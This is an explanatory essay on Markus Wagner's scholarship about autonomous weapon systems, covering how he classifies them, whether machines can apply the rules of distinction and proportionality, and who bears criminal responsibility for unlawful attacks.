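# Markus Wagner on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict

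## Wagner's work and his definition of an autonomous weapon

Markus Wagner is a professor of law at the University of Wollongong in Australia. Between about 2011 and 2019 he wrote a series of papers on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human input. He argued that the law of armed conflict leaves very little room for using them lawfully, that they make it harder to determine who is responsible for a war crime, and that they make war politically easier to start and to prolong. By his own account, nobody had yet used such weapons in combat for most of that period.

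### Career and writings

Wagner studied law at Giessen in Germany, where he finished his first degree in 2002 and a master's in international law three years later, according to his University of Wollongong profile page, *Professor Markus Wagner*. Between the two degrees he had a post at a Max Planck Institute in Heidelberg that specialises in public and international law, and during that time he also served as legal counsel to Germany's mission to the United Nations in New York. He earned an LL.M. from Stanford in 2006, clerked for Aharon Barak, then President of the Supreme Court of Israel, and joined the Brussels office of the law firm WilmerHale in 2007. He taught at the University of Miami from 2009 to 2016 and at Warwick until 2018, when he moved to Wollongong. He has been a full professor there since January 2024.

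Wagner's recent research is mainly in international economic law. He leads a project called Weaponised Trade and studies food law, including the regulation of cultivated meat. Most of his writing on autonomous weapons dates from his Miami years.

- "Taking Humans Out of the Loop" (2011), in volume 21 of the *Journal of Law, Information and Science*, takes up what the loss of the human operator means for the law of armed conflict.
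- *Beyond the Drone Debate* (2012), a short paper for the American Society of International Law, turns from piloted drones to autonomy.
- *Autonomy in the Battlespace* (2012), a book chapter, sorts unmanned weapons into three classes and measures the autonomous class against two basic rules of targeting.
- *The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law* (2014), in the *Vanderbilt Journal of Transnational Law*, adds criminal responsibility, ethics and politics.
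- *New Technologies Symposium* (2019), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, reviews a book on new technologies by the military lawyer William Boothby.

Wagner also gave talks on the subject. The earliest, *The Battlefield from Afar* (2011), was a seminar at Oxford. In 2015 he returned to Giessen to lecture on autonomous weapon systems and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments have discussed these systems. The University of Miami reported on the lecture in *Professor Markus Wagner Presents on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015).

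Wagner's conclusion became less strict over these years. In the 2012 chapter he held that the law permits AWS "only in the rarest of circumstances", so rarely that they would be useless. "Given current technology", he wrote in the Vanderbilt article two years later, a military could use AWS in only a very narrow set of situations. He added that no country should deploy fully autonomous systems until it had made sure that they met the legal requirements, and until the ethical and political questions had been answered in ways that the international community would generally support. By 2019 he was calling Boothby's middle position "sensible" because it leaves room for future technology to solve problems that now look intractable. Throughout, he based his view on what machines could do at the time and did not argue that no machine could ever comply with the law.

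Wagner had no leading role in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary tool, published in July 2025, that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's list of the thirteen experts who led the drafting does not include him, and his University of Wollongong profile does not mention the Code or general-purpose AI. Marietje Schaake chaired the Code's Working Group 4, on internal risk management and governance, with Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel as vice-chairs.

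### The law he applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a conflict fight, regardless of whether anyone had the right to start it. In the 2012 chapter, Wagner describes IHL as a tension between military necessity, which allows the force needed to weaken the enemy, and humanity, which restrains that force. Lawyers disagree about where the balance lies. Wagner thinks interpretation has been drifting toward the humanitarian side, and he sees a sign of this in the field's change of name from "law of war" to "law of armed conflict" and then to "international humanitarian law".

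Wagner's legal argument relies mainly on two rules, distinction and proportionality. Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality bans an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose an ammunition depot stands next to an apartment block. Distinction allows an attacker to target the depot but not the block. Proportionality would still prohibit attacking the depot if the expected deaths in the block were excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying it.

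The main written source for both is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and codifies the targeting rules for international armed conflicts. Distinction also applies to states that never joined the treaty. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice counted it among the "intransgressible" principles of customary law, which binds states through their general practice. Wagner traces the principle to a declaration that governments signed in St Petersburg in 1868.

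None of these rules mentions a particular technology. Wagner calls this a functional approach and concludes that if the existing rules are adequate for AWS, there may be no need for a new legal framework. In 2019 he agreed with Boothby that the existing law of weapons determines whether a new weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I provides for a weapons review, in which a state checks whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

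Although the label "autonomous" has no legal force of its own, Wagner puts much effort into defining it because he uses it to mark the point at which software takes over judgments that the law of armed conflict has always left to people.

### Three classes of weapon

Wagner presents autonomy as the latest stage of a long development. Nikola Tesla patented a remotely operated boat in 1898. In the Second World War, the German army used Goliath, a cable-controlled vehicle packed with explosives, without much success. Israel flew drones over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in 1982. The number of unmanned aircraft in the US military rose from 167 in 2002 to more than 7,000 a decade later, and annual US spending on them rose from $667 million in the 2001 budget to $3.9 billion in the 2012 budget. A person still flew or supervised these machines, but in a 2009 roadmap the US Department of Defense anticipated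 "a high level of autonomous tactical behavior". Wagner built his classification to separate the weapons that armies had from the ones that the department anticipated.

**Remotely operated systems** have a human at the controls throughout. Wagner's examples are the Predator and the Reaper, armed American drones whose crews control them by satellite, often from thousands of miles away. One operator may handle several aircraft at once, but a person still decides whether and how to attack, so Wagner concludes that it remains clear who is responsible.

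**Automated systems** run without an operator once they are in use, because people have loaded the necessary data beforehand. Wagner's early examples are the V-1 flying bomb and the V-2 rocket, which Germany fired at Britain. His modern ones include automated sentry guns and sensor-fused ammunition, which uses sensors to find its target after firing. These weapons detect the kind of threat they were built to counter and fire or detonate on certain cues.

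**Autonomous systems** do not depend on human input during deployment or immediately before it. They identify and engage targets "without being programmed to target a specific object". People still refuel and arm the machine and send it out, but software then decides which targets to attack, when and how. According to the 2014 article, the system first selects and acquires a target, then chooses a route to it, decides whether to use force and picks the weapon.

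The weapons differ in what a person has decided by the time they strike. The Reaper's crew has decided to hit a particular vehicle at that moment. The people who launched a V-1 had decided to hit a place, and nothing on board could pick another. With an autonomous system, a commander has decided to send a machine into an area, and a programmer may have written the targeting criteria long before, but no human has looked at the particular truck or person and judged it a lawful target.

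The sentry gun fits Wagner's classification less well. It fires at whatever sets off its sensors, so nobody gives it a specific object in advance either, and his phrase about a "specific object" does not separate it from the autonomous class. His remark that the first two classes keep a human operator in the loop does not help much, because he also writes that automated systems involve no operator during deployment. The remaining difference is one of degree. The people who install a sentry gun choose its position, field of fire and cues, and leave the software one narrow decision, whereas an autonomous system would make many decisions, over a wide area, in situations that nobody had listed beforehand. That is a reasonable place to draw a line, though Wagner admits that the classes are hard to keep apart in some situations. He also notes that the cues of automated weapons already raise a question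 of distinction.

A sentry gun that fires by itself selects and attacks targets without further human input, so it is an AWS under the usual short definition given at the start of this section, but an automated system under Wagner's. By 2019 he had moved closer to a definition by function. In the Opinio Juris post, Wagner welcomed Boothby's account of an AWS as a system programmed "to apply reasoning" to determine whether something is a target and whether to attack it, within parameters that people have set. He was also glad that Boothby had avoided definitions that refer to "higher-level intent". Under such definitions, a weapon that chose its own targets would not count as autonomous unless it could also understand a commander's wider purpose.

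A further difficulty is that one machine can belong to several classes. The Global Hawk, an unarmed American surveillance aircraft, flies either automatically or by remote control. An armed successor could carry out three kinds of attack. In the first, a pilot steers it over the satellite link and fires at a vehicle. In the second, the pilot enters the coordinates of a radar station, and the aircraft flies there and destroys it. In the third, the link fails, and the software searches the area, classifies a truck as military and attacks it. Each attack falls into a different class, although the aircraft itself has not changed.

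In a note to *Beyond the Drone Debate*, Wagner wrote that an AWS can operate in any of the three modes, depending on the circumstances. On that wording, the imaginary aircraft is an AWS even while the pilot is pulling the trigger, because the term depends on what the machine can do. His legal concerns depend instead on the mode in use. The pilot who fires at the vehicle applies the rules and answers for the result, just as a Reaper's crew does, and only the attack on the truck raises the problems Wagner has in mind. The two readings are compatible if they are used for different purposes. A weapons review has to cover the most autonomous mode available, since Article 36 covers use that would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. An investigation after an attack has to establish which mode was running at that moment.

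### Whether anyone has used one

In 2012 Wagner wrote that AWS, unlike the other two classes, "have not been deployed in combat". This remained the common view for some years. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Their Compatibility with International Humanitarian Law*, Brenneke (2018) still described the technology as something research was heading toward but nobody had yet developed.

The claim that autonomous weapons do not yet exist is no longer safe to repeat, and it was never true if the term covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human input. In 1943 the United States began using the Mark 24 "Fido" against German submarines. This torpedo used microphones to steer itself toward a target, and its operators did not specify which submarine to hit. Wagner's scheme would class Fido with sentry guns as an automated weapon, because it follows a single cue, sound,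 in a setting where little else makes that sound.

It is less clear whether any weapons meet his narrower definition. Over the past ten years, developers have produced weapons that use artificial intelligence to navigate, identify targets and destroy them with little or no human intervention. But most military drones in 2025 still needed a human to control them, and governments had no agreed definition of an AWS for classifying the rest. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, treats AWS as already deployed and accuses their critics of ignoring how they are deployed and defining them too broadly. The second criticism fits Wagner's 2012 definition rather badly, since he excludes sentry guns and sensor-fused ammunition.

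The best-known possible case of a first lethal use of an autonomous weapon comes from Libya in 2020, where forces of the UN-backed Government of National Accord fought those of Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. The claim goes back to a report submitted to the UN Security Council in 2021. *AI in Warfare & Lethal Autonomy* (Sobotta, 2026), a student presentation from Potsdam, still puts a question mark after the words "first ever kill". This caution is sensible because the case counts under Wagner's definition only if software chose the target without an operator making the decision. Investigators can seldom establish that from wreckage alone when the machine can also be flown by remote control.

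## Whether a machine can apply the rules on targets and civilian harm

Wagner's legal case depends on a contrast between two kinds of judgment. Quantitative judgment matches measurable features, such as a vehicle's length, against a stored description. Qualitative judgment weighs context, intention and value. He set the argument out most fully in the 2012 chapter, and it comes down to four steps:

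1. Distinction and proportionality both require qualitative judgment.
2. Computers are good at quantitative work and, so far, bad at qualitative judgment.
3. A military can therefore use an AWS lawfully only where no such judgment will come up. The target must be remote, the chance of civilian involvement must be minimal, and the attacker must be certain of both when the mission begins.
4. The great majority of operations are not like that, because modern armies fight among civilians.

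Wagner's argument would fail if machines acquired the judgment the rules require, if people could exercise that judgment in advance, or if enough fighting took place where there are no civilians. Other writers have made all three replies, mostly to Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban, rather than to Wagner.

### Telling targets from civilians

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I sets out the duty of distinction, and Article 52(2) defines a military objective. The object must contribute effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. An ammunition depot qualifies by its nature and a mountain pass by its location. "Purpose" means the enemy's intended future use of an object, and "use" means its current use, so a school can become a military objective when troops move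 in.

Software with a camera and a map can largely assess an object's nature and location, but its purpose and use depend on what people are doing or planning. An individual's status can also depend on this. Article 51(3) protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that direct participation means an individual's specific involvement in acts of hostility, as distinct from the general conduct of war. A farmer who shoots at a patrol is a lawful target while he is shooting, but a neighbour who sells bread to the insurgents is not.

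Under Article 50(1) of the treaty, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Wagner infers that an AWS must abort an attack when the target's status is in doubt.

Wagner thought some targets were easier for a machine to recognise than others. In 2012, some weapons could already recognise a military target by comparing its shape and dimensions with stored ones, and he expected this to become accurate enough for certain types of target in the near future. A tank is the obvious candidate because it is military by nature, whoever is driving it, so its measurements are most of what a machine needs to classify it. A person's shape does not show whether they are a military target. Wagner mentions John Canning's proposal that armed machines should attack only weapons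 and never people, and answers that this would not help somebody who carries a rifle for hunting or for protection.

His main example, adapted from Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello, takes place in a village whose inhabitants carry the kirpan, a ceremonial Sikh dagger, for purely religious reasons. Soldiers have received a false tip that insurgents are hiding in a house. As they are about to enter the compound, some boys with kirpans run toward the gate after a ball. Their father realises what could happen, screams at them in a language the soldiers do not understand, and heads for the gate. Wagner expects a human to see children at play and a frightened parent. But the speed, the direction, the blades and the loudness of the father's voice would be the same if two armed attackers were closing in with a third, agitated one behind them. To tell the difference, an observer has to know what a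 kirpan is and recognise a father's fear for his children, and Wagner judged that this was far beyond the robotics of the time.

The presumption of civilian status makes the example less damaging than it looks, because a machine that cannot tell that the boys are playing only has to register that it is unsure and hold its fire. Nathan Wood, who works on the ethics of war, develops this point in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. Where fighters wear no uniforms, human soldiers cannot tell them from civilians either, and the law often requires soldiers to wait until somebody does something hostile. In Wood's view, object recognition can often establish whether a person is armed and aiming the weapon at someone, and a machine that fired only at such people would spare the boys. It would also spare a lookout, a man directing mortar fire by telephone and a woman burying a bomb, all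 of whom may be lawful targets. Wood accepts this, but it is harder to accept if the machine is there to protect the soldiers at the gate, since waiting for the first hostile act could get one of them killed.

Holding fire when in doubt also works only if the machine measures doubt well. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, suggest that software could attach values to what its sensors detect. A child-sized figure would lower the probability that the target is a combatant, and a weapon would raise it. The boys with kirpans would trigger both cues. The paper adds that the presumption applies only when there is enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. Someone would have to set that threshold in advance. Schmitt and Thurnher expect the programming to be very difficult, and they would tolerate more doubt on a "hot" battlefield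 than in a quiet area.

A different objection is that real soldiers can misread a scene that the human in Wagner's story reads correctly. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, describe a similar real case from Afghanistan. American soldiers saw a group of people cutting grass with sickles in an area where Americans had been attacked before. They mistook the sickles for guns. They also took the group for men, because the women had removed their headscarves to carry the grass in. The soldiers opened fire, killing one and injuring four, all aged between six and seventeen. Trabucco and Heller connect such mistakes with stress, lack of sleep, the expectation of meeting an enemy, and an experimental finding that people holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands. Soldiers also misidentify vehicles. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks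 and Bradley fighting vehicles lost.

Wagner concedes in passing that humans could make the same mistakes, but he doesn't consider what follows from this. It matters because the law requires attackers to be reasonable, not infallible. If a machine made fewer wrong identifications than competent soldiers in the same place, it would be hard to argue that using it there violated distinction. Nobody yet knows where that is true. Trabucco and Heller say that systematic comparison of soldiers and machines is "completely absent", and they admit that machine judgment still lags behind human judgment. They conclude only that autonomous weapons will eventually do better in some situations.

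### What recognition software can do now

Trabucco and Heller's other scenario is a useful test of the technology. An attacker sees a civilian truck, loaded with building supplies, near enemy forces. To spare it, the attacker has to identify it as a vehicle, then as a truck rather than a tank, then as civilian, and finally as carrying building supplies rather than ammunition. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is strongest for the early steps.

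*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) covers only the first task. Its researchers tested publicly available detectors on new military imagery but merged tanks, cars and buses into a single class, "vehicle", so the test did not measure whether a detector could tell a bus from a tank.

Radar has produced encouraging results in telling one type of vehicle from another. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), researchers trained recognition software on simulated radar images. The software reached an accuracy of 80.58% with one simulator and 86.35% with another, and combining them added about 1.6 points. It mistook 20.4% of the images of the T-72 tank for the T-62, another tank. This hardly matters for the purposes of distinction, and accuracy rose to 92.14% when the two tanks were counted as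 one class. The software did best on the D7, a bulldozer, which it identified 99% of the time.

These results broadly support Wagner's prediction about easy targets, although the standard test uses nearly the same view for training and testing. In that test, on a widely used collection of radar images of ten vehicle types called MSTAR, the software trains on pictures taken at an angle of 17 degrees and is tested on pictures taken at 15 degrees. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) investigates whether such software has learned to recognize the vehicle or the background. One of its more demanding tests uses 97,375 images of forty civilian vehicle models, with two simple scenes for training and three cluttered ones for testing. Software that had learned the background could misidentify a vehicle with high confidence in a new place, so a rule to hold fire when in doubt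 would not help.

These tests also don't measure whether a system can tell what a vehicle is being used for. A D7 bulldozer clearing a village road looks much the same on radar as one digging trenches for infantry, but the second is a military objective because of its use. A 99% recognition rate doesn't help distinguish them. The problem is not unusual, since Wood notes that both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles for supply, medical evacuation and assaults.

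Wagner's picture of software that checks a target against pre-programmed shapes is out of date, because developers now train systems on examples. Hale (2026) reports in *Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* that a company called Enabled Intelligence is set to use 500,000 hours of video from the war to train AI for drones. Video shows behaviour as well as shapes, so a system could learn signs of military use that nobody wrote down as a rule. It would still be calculating with numbers, but the line between quantitative matching and a grasp of context is much less clear than it was in 2012. A machine could now plausibly recognise a ball game on video, though it would be harder to do so within a second or two, from a bad angle, on a computer small enough for a drone.

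*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that both sides already use drones with AI, and that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, expects that AI may be taking the lead in combat decisions by 2027. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer and readable object-recognition code in the wreckage of such a drone. The news site tagged the attack as a strike on civilians. Code of that kind can find a type of object, but deciding whether the object is a lawful target requires much more.

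### How much room empty places leave

Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that an AWS that cannot distinguish military targets from civilians can still be lawful, because a weapon that is unlawful in itself is different from a lawful weapon used unlawfully. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, so it was illegal to fire them at cities but not at troops in open desert. Schmitt would likewise allow an undiscriminating AWS to attack a tank formation in a remote desert, or to operate from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes. He and Thurnher add that the attacker must be able to confine the machine to the area, and arguably to a period of time, because few places stay empty of civilians for long.

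Wagner says almost the same about remote targets. But he thought such permission would rarely be useful, and his examples come from counter-insurgency in places like Afghanistan, where fighters and civilians live side by side. Wood starts instead from wars between regular armies, which spend much of their effort destroying each other's equipment. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, warships are not easily confused with civilian vessels, and systems that shoot down incoming missiles face only hostile targets. Wood says that the vast majority of AWS now in use or in development are meant for targets of this sort. Many of these weapons would count as automated under Wagner's narrower definition, so they do not refute him directly, but they do show that an attacker can make wide use of machines that never have to interpret a person's behaviour. Of the four steps, the claim that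 hardly any operations are suitable has held up least well over time.

### Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage

If the machine correctly identifies a tank with people nearby, the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) requires the attacker to weigh the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage against the military advantage. Under Article 57(2), those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain if the expected harm would be excessive. If it becomes apparent during the attack that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must stop. The test depends on what the attacker expected, so an attack can be lawful even if the actual civilian harm is far greater.

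The treaty gives no value for "excessive", and Wagner thinks it could not, because what is excessive depends on the circumstances and civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. He quotes a 2000 report to the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, according to which one "cannot easily assess the value of innocent human lives" as against a military objective. An AWS would have to put a value on the military advantage, estimate the civilian harm from each weapon it could use, and compare the two.

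Better sensors cannot determine how much weight software should give to civilian deaths when comparing them with military advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers that are not Wagner's, that the software permits an attack if the advantage score is at least as high as the expected number of civilian deaths multiplied by a weight per death. The advantage score is 60, and the expected number of deaths is four. With a weight of 10, the harm is 4 × 10 = 40 and the software permits the attack, but with a weight of 20, the harm is 80 and it does not. Any weight above 15 rules out the attack, even though the sensors, the target and the casualty estimate stay the same. The advantage score is also a judgment. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that destroying a command post brings more advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat.

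In a piloted attack, somebody makes this judgment with the target in view. With an AWS, Wagner argues, people have to make it at the programming stage, for situations they have not seen. That raises the question of whose judgment the programmers should use. He cites a case from the writer P. W. Singer. A general in his office on another continent watched two hours of live video of a compound, then ordered it destroyed although there were civilians in it. Insurgents had been going in and out, openly carrying weapons, and the general reasoned that this should have warned the civilians that the place was now a target.

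Wagner calls the general's application of the law debatable at the very least. Civilians who fail to leave are still civilians, and their deaths still count in the proportionality assessment. The general's mistake would affect one compound, but if software were modeled on his reasoning, every machine running it would repeat the mistake. A human rights lawyer would weigh the deaths differently, and Wagner sees no single set of proportionality assessments that a programmer could adopt.

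Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the decision comes early but do not think this makes it unlawful. Militaries already use a standard procedure to estimate civilian casualties from a weapon's precision, its blast and the buildings around the target, and a machine could do something similar. It could not weigh the military advantage by itself any time soon, so a human would set a limit beforehand. For example, the software might accept at most one expected civilian death for an enemy tank, which they consider generally reasonable in intense fighting. If a tank was not worth even one civilian life at that stage of the war, the commander would not deploy the machine. More advanced versions would let the operator change the limit by radio, or raise it automatically when the machine found a concentration of tanks.

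A fixed limit on expected civilian deaths is the best answer to Wagner on proportionality, because a person makes the value judgment and the machine only estimates and counts. There is some precedent for this in a US military concept called the Non-combatant Casualty Value. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests how language models choose targets, takes its threshold for acceptable civilian harm from that concept. But the machine still has to recognise civilians to count them correctly, and a fixed limit does not account for changes in military advantage. If a bus pulls up beside a targeted tank, the expected deaths exceed the limit and the machine breaks off the attack. If the tank turns out to have been abandoned, the advantage has nearly vanished, but the expected deaths are the same, so the attack is still allowed. Article 57(2) requires the attacker to stop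 in both situations if the change becomes apparent. A low limit reduces the damage from such errors but does not prevent them.

Wood goes further and argues that the law will sometimes require an attacker to choose the AWS. In his example, an enemy command centre in a city has up to ten civilians inside, and its military value would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone would recognise soldiers by their combat dress, but would probably also shoot three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood says that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the duty to minimise harm favours the drone. He thinks critics who object that the drone targets civilians have misread the rule of distinction, which binds the people who attack and not their equipment,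 since a bomb cannot tell civilians from soldiers either.

Before the bomb is released, a person has already made most of the judgements that Wagner worries about leaving to a machine. Somebody has chosen the building, established that it is a command centre, estimated who is inside and judged how many deaths destroying it would justify. If a drone were sent to search a whole district for targets, nobody would have made those judgements before it left.

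### Whether such judgment can be coded at all

Wagner makes two claims without separating them. One is about the machines of 2012 to 2014, and he hedges it with phrases like "at this time" and "at least at this stage". That claim has weakened, though unevenly. Software now recognises many kinds of equipment well under test conditions, and learning from examples has replaced much of the rule-writing he had in mind. The published tests hardly examine whether software can reliably establish what an ambiguous vehicle or person is doing in a war zone, so they give little reason to think it can, but they do not show that it cannot.

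Wagner also claims that proportionality may be impossible to code even beyond "the foreseeable future". He argues that there is no formula for it, that states still disagree about its terms after decades of discussion, and that the result depends on who does the weighing, none of which more computing power would change.

But this argument proves less than Wagner wants. If reasonable commanders can lawfully reach different answers, a machine only needs to stay within the range that the law allows, and a cautious programmer can aim for the strict end of it. Wagner himself says that commanders have some, but not unlimited, discretion. They can disagree about the middle of the range and still agree that killing fifty people to destroy one truck is excessive.

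The remaining part of the claim concerns who must make the judgment. Article 57(2) addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. Wood agrees, and says that an AWS does not act but only executes a process that a combatant has started. On that view, a human must always make the judgment, and must know the weapon and the place well enough to make it before launch. How long that judgment stays valid depends on the mission. A commander can foresee nearly everything a machine will meet if it is sent against a tank column in the desert for ten minutes, but not if it is released over a populated district for a day. Wagner's objection still largely applies in the second case.

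## Who answers for an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon

Wagner doubted that the law could reliably hold people responsible when an AWS kills someone it should have spared, even though they seem the obvious ones to blame if they have to make the legal judgments before launch. His Vanderbilt article starts from the history of military and police crimes, for which courts usually punished the people who fought or stood guard at the front and rarely the superiors who had designed the system. The Nuremberg and Tokyo tribunals changed this somewhat when they tried senior officials after the Second World War, but Wagner thinks the pattern persists. An AWS removes the soldier at the front, whom courts found easiest to convict, so accountability depends more on whether they can convict anyone further from the fighting.

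### The case Wagner has in mind

Wagner describes two "paradoxes". The first is that people who plan an operation with autonomous weapons are further from the fighting than before, physically, psychologically and in time, and have less influence over it. The second is that greater autonomy, the feature that distinguishes these weapons, also makes it harder to assign responsibility for what they do. Wagner also expected tight budgets to lead militaries to have a team of operators oversee a large force instead of controlling single vehicles, so the operator in charge might have no time to examine a particular attack.

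The claim about influence is debatable. A commander can set an autonomous weapon's targets, area and running time more precisely than she can control how a frightened young soldier will react under fire. She loses influence mainly after launch, when a soldier could still notice that the situation has changed and refuse to shoot.

Wagner excludes malfunctions, which can affect any weapon, and tampering. He also excludes a weapon that does not follow specific directions, because its use would be illegal anyway. The hard case that remains is a weapon that follows its code but produces an unlawful result nobody foresaw. When the software learns from examples, such a result is hard to distinguish from a malfunction, because a recognition program could mistake a stretcher for a mortar even if every component worked as built.

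A war crime requires mens rea, a guilty state of mind. Crootof explains in *War Torts* (2016) that the accused must have acted "willfully", meaning intentionally or recklessly. Helping to cause the attack is not enough (Justice in Conflict, *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, 2025). A reckless person knows of a substantial risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person fails to notice one they should have noticed. Crootof thinks autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody should then face criminal liability. Lawyers call it an accountability gap when a weapon causes unlawful harm and no person meets the conditions for legal responsibility.

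### The machine and its programmers

Wagner thinks blaming the machine itself is theoretically possible but not useful. Most legal systems require some form of moral agency for criminal guilt, and an autonomous weapon has none. It cannot suffer from punishment or be deterred by the threat of it. Switching off the machine that fired would achieve little, because every other machine with the same code would have the same fault, and Wagner thinks a military is unlikely to shut down the whole fleet because of the cost. He seems too pessimistic about this, since air forces do ground a type of aircraft after a crash. But grounding a fleet is a safety measure and doesn't settle whether anyone was guilty.

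Programmers are more realistic defendants, since their software determines what the weapon does. Someone who deliberately writes code to commit a crime has the necessary intent. Without that intent, Wagner writes, a programmer would be liable only for negligence, which is difficult to show. A machine that must use discretion on a changing battlefield will do things its makers could not predict. Its code may come from several sources and behave unexpectedly in combination, or react differently depending on which sensor supplies the data. Wagner would therefore limit liability for negligence to systems that do not learn from their own past behaviour, and to designers who carelessly supervised the development of software for discretionary decisions.

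Even this limited liability would not amount to guilt for a war crime. Negligence is enough for some offences under national law, such as negligent homicide, but not for war crimes, as Bo (2024) notes in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for indiscriminate attacks, but lawyers still disagree about whether it is enough under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. A programmer who overlooked an obvious flaw would therefore not be guilty of a war crime, but one who saw it and delivered the software anyway might be, depending on which court hears the case.

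Bo is mainly concerned with a different obstacle, the difficulty of deciding whether a programmer can be the cause of an attack that happens much later and far away. Under the simplest legal test, the accused person caused the harm if it would not have happened without their act. This test covers too many people, since the attack might also not have happened without the company that made the camera. Bo prefers theories that limit causation to risks that the person could understand and foresee, and that it was part of their job to prevent.

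On this approach, a programmer whose badly designed algorithm confuses crutches with rifles may have caused the deaths that follow. If somebody else mislabelled the training pictures and the programmer could not have foreseen it, the programmer did not cause the deaths. Jamming, hacking and sudden changes in enemy tactics may also be beyond a programmer's control, unless the programmer could have foreseen them and protected the weapon against them. Bo adds that a military might need programmers to update a system or change its target parameters just before or even during an operation, when they would know much more about the particular attack.

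Bo's approach is a good answer to the objection that programmers are too remote, but it deals less well with the number of people involved. Developers, data labellers and component makers each have their own duties, and a risk that arises only when their work is combined may fall outside all of those duties. Bo acknowledges that this makes it hard to identify who is responsible.

She also describes a civilian case in which the person nearest the accident bore the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was allegedly streaming television on her phone. American accident investigators found failings by both the driver and Uber. Prosecutors charged the driver, but the authorities dropped the criminal investigation of Uber.

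### The commander

Wagner calls the officers who set the parameters of an engagement a "natural starting point" for responsibility. He distinguishes their direct responsibility for acts or omissions that support a violation from command responsibility, which is a superior's liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes.

In the clearest cases, the commander is directly responsible. If she sends an AWS into a village because she knows it will shoot civilians there, she is using it as she might use artillery, and neither its autonomy nor its lack of moral agency gives her a defence.

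Command responsibility is a poorer fit. Sehrawat (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon System and Command Responsibility*, lists its three elements:

1. The superior has effective control over subordinates.
2. The superior knows, or has reason to know, that they are about to commit or have committed international crimes.
3. The superior fails to take reasonable and necessary measures to prevent, punish or report the crimes.

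Sehrawat thinks international courts could apply this doctrine to AWS. But the customary rule he quotes concerns war crimes "committed by their subordinates", and a machine that cannot form intent may not be able to commit a crime. Rethinking SLIC, a project on liability for international crimes, raises this difficulty. If there is no underlying crime, the commander has not failed to prevent one, and she cannot punish the machine either.

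Command responsibility still applies when the subordinate is a person. If a captain recklessly launches an AWS into a crowded district, and a colonel knows about it and does nothing, the colonel can be liable for the captain's crime. But the captain has to be guilty first, so the doctrine cannot make a commander liable if nobody further down the chain of command had the necessary state of mind.

The American legal scholar Jens David Ohlin argues that commanders can and should be held responsible for perpetrating war crimes through an autonomous weapon. He accepts that soldiers facing a sophisticated machine will have to treat it as if it had beliefs and aims to make sense of its behaviour. But he denies that this relieves any human of responsibility. At Nuremberg and in later trials, courts held defendants responsible for crimes committed by a figurative "machine", such as a concentration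 camp. Ohlin thinks the law can apply the same framework to a literal machine.

This removes the need for a guilty subordinate, because the commander is herself the perpetrator. The comparison is weaker for the case that worries Wagner, since the people who ran the camps knew what the camps did. Ohlin concedes that many AWS cases will depend on a commander's recklessness, and that international criminal law has not developed a coherent way of prosecuting it. He and Wagner therefore disagree less than they first appear to. On Wagner's argument, a commander who knew what would happen could still be held responsible, and Ohlin has no ready solution for cases of recklessness.

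### Assigning responsibility in advance

Wagner wants states to decide who can be held responsible, and under what circumstances, before they deploy any autonomous weapons and ideally before they develop the technology further. Otherwise, he fears "organized irresponsibility", in which many people contribute to an attack and each can plausibly blame someone else when it goes wrong.

He tests the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons (3000.09) against this demand. The directive required anyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons to use "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Wagner calls this laudable but says it does not clearly deal with unpredictable behaviour. An operator can hardly take care to avoid something she cannot foresee. He adds that a fully predictable system would arguably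 not be autonomous under the directive's own definition.

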